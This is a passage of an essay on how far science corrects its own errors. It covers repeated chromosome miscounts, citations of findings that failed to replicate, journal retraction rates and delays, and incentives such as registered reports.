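Dozens of scientists repeated Painter's mistaken count of 48 chromosomes because they already knew the accepted answer, so their counts did not test his. When two chromosomes overlap, an observer has to decide whether to count one or two, and someone who expects 48 has a reason to keep looking until the count reaches 48. Their agreement on a wrong number would have been astonishing if they had counted independently, without knowing what others had found.

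### What famous corrections leave out

All three stories end with a correction, but we can't use them to estimate how often science corrects its errors, because errors that nobody has found could not have been included.

Proofreaders can estimate how many misprints they have missed. Suppose one reader finds 30 misprints in a book, another finds 24, and 20 of these are the same. The second reader found two thirds of the first reader's misprints, so 24 is probably about two thirds of the total, which would be 36. Together they have found 34, so about two remain. But if some misprints are hard for everyone to notice, both readers will tend to miss them and the estimate will be too low. The scientists who counted chromosomes likewise tended to miss the same errors.

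The three cases are also unusual because the claims mattered to so many people. Physicists around the world began looking for the mistake in OPERA's result within days. Most findings get no such attention, and Romero points out in *Philosophy of Science and The Replicability Crisis* that no one has ever tried to replicate most of them. Matthew Makel and colleagues estimated in 2012 that only about 1% of the articles in leading psychology journals since 1900 were replications. To learn how often errors survive, researchers need samples of claims that they didn't choose for their interesting outcomes. SCORE's sample of published claims comes closer to this, although practical constraints affected which papers its teams could replicate.

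### Citations after a failed replication

Finding an error doesn't help much if scientists keep relying on the original result. *When Does Science Self-Correct?* (von Hippel, 2023), a guest post for the Good Science Project, reports that seven years after the large psychology replication project of 2015, the findings that had failed to replicate were still getting as many citations as those that had replicated. The papers citing the failed findings rarely mentioned the failure.

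Von Hippel had followed 98 of the original articles in an earlier study. A failed replication reduced later citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, and this reduction was not significantly different from zero. Fewer than 3% of the papers that cited an original study also cited its replication. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) found a similar pattern in a study that also covered economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. After a finding failed to replicate, only 12% of citations to it acknowledged the failure.

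Psychologists do seem to respond to failed replications, but slowly. Cory Clark, Paul Connor and Calvin Isch (2023) studied 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate, and estimated that publishing the failure reduced citations by 14% on average. The reduction grew over time, but even a 14% drop leaves most of a paper's influence in place. Citation counts are a crude measure of influence, though, because a paper may cite a finding to criticise it.

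Scientists may also have good reasons not to drop a finding after one failed replication. In 1988 the German psychologist Fritz Strack and colleagues reported that people found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which forces a kind of smile. A large replication in 2016 found no such effect. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, Strack replied that the new participants knew a camera was filming them and may have behaved differently. This was Duhem's problem again, but other researchers could test Strack's explanation. In 2022 an international team that included Strack published a study of 3,878 people. Deliberately imitating a smile made people slightly happier, which gave some support to the broader idea that smiling can affect how people feel, but the evidence for the pen method was inconclusive.

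### Retractions and delays

Journals can formally withdraw, or retract, a paper. They retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record at the time, according to an analysis by *Nature*. More than 8,000 of these came from one publisher, Hindawi, which retracted them after discovering large-scale manipulation of its peer review. In the same analysis, the retraction rate was about 0.2% of published papers.

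Journals don't normally retract a paper just because a replication fails, so the 0.2% retraction rate doesn't measure the share of papers that are wrong. Ferric Fang, Grant Steen and Arturo Casadevall examined about 2,000 retracted biomedical papers in 2012 and attributed two thirds of the retractions to misconduct and about a fifth to honest error. A rising number of retractions may therefore mean more fraud, better detection or both.

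In 2013 the same three researchers reported an average delay of about 33 months between publication and retraction. The average was about 50 months for papers published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Part of that improvement is an artefact, because the later papers had less time to be retracted before the study ended. Some will have been retracted since, which would raise their average.

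A retraction doesn't always reach the people who use the paper. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021) examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 5.4% acknowledged that it had been retracted.

Authors could often correct the record sooner, since they know the weaknesses of their own work. Julia Rohrer and colleagues invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer trusted one of their own published findings. The Association for Psychological Science's *Right side of wrong* reports that the project produced 13 such statements. In *A self-correcting fallacy*, Rohrer says that researchers rarely correct their published work and expect corrections to harm their reputations.

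### Incentives to correct

The medical researcher John Ioannidis argues in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012) that science doesn't correct itself by default. He distinguishes "unchallenged fallacies", false findings that nobody tries to replicate, from "perpetuated fallacies", which survive because the replications are biased too. He thinks the two together may make up most of the published evidence in several fields, including much of psychology. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but he is right that a field's credibility can fall as well as rise.

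An invented example shows why eventual correction may not be enough. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 claims a year, 300 of them false, and each false claim has a 2% chance of being exposed in any year. After ten years, about 2,700 of the 3,000 false claims will still be unexposed, even though each will almost certainly be exposed eventually, as Peirce hoped. If scientists raised the yearly chance of exposure to 10%, the number would fall to about 1,800.

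In Felipe Romero's modern version of Peirce's thesis, if researchers keep replicating an experiment and combine the results in a meta-analysis, their estimate should converge on the true effect. Romero and Sprenger (2021) say this version makes the thesis testable, and Romero tested it in computer simulations of scientific communities. Romero (2016), in *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?*, reports that the same statistical methods may or may not converge, depending on the scientific community. According to another abstract of the paper, the conditions that matter are the available resources, the experimenters' biases and the norms of publication. Publication bias, for example, can keep the estimate wrong no matter how many studies there are.

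Romero traces much of the problem to the priority rule, the custom of rewarding whoever publishes a discovery first. A scientist who checks someone else's result gets little credit for confirming it and may make an enemy by refuting it. Psychologists launched a journal for replications in 1979, but it closed after three issues.

Researchers often prefer to test the same idea in a new way, which looks more original but can make matters worse. If 100 teams each test a false theory with a different experiment, and only the five or so that get positive results by chance publish, readers will see no evidence against the theory, and the evidence for it will look strong because it comes from several different experiments.

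Bruner and Holman (2018), in *Self-Correction in Science*, reply that science can correct itself if scientists care about the truth and keep developing new methods of inference. The corrections for publication bias are an imperfect example of such methods. A commitment to truth is harder to maintain when people lose their jobs because of it.

Correction can also happen without leaving a record. Peterson and Panofsky (2021), in *Self-correction in science*, distinguish replications that aim to check a result from "integrative" ones, in which scientists repeat an experiment to use it in their own work. A chemist who can't get a published reaction to work may stop using it. Studies of citations and published replications will miss some of these corrections, and so will other chemists if nobody tells them the reaction failed. Von Hippel argues that chemistry and physics correct themselves better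 than the social sciences do.

Changing researchers' incentives can change what gets published. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan of a study and agrees to publish it before anyone knows the result. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. They found that 96% of the ordinary articles reported support for their first hypothesis, but only 44% of the registered reports did. Some of the difference may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas or for replications they expect to fail. Separating this from the effect of the format would require assigning studies to the two formats at random.
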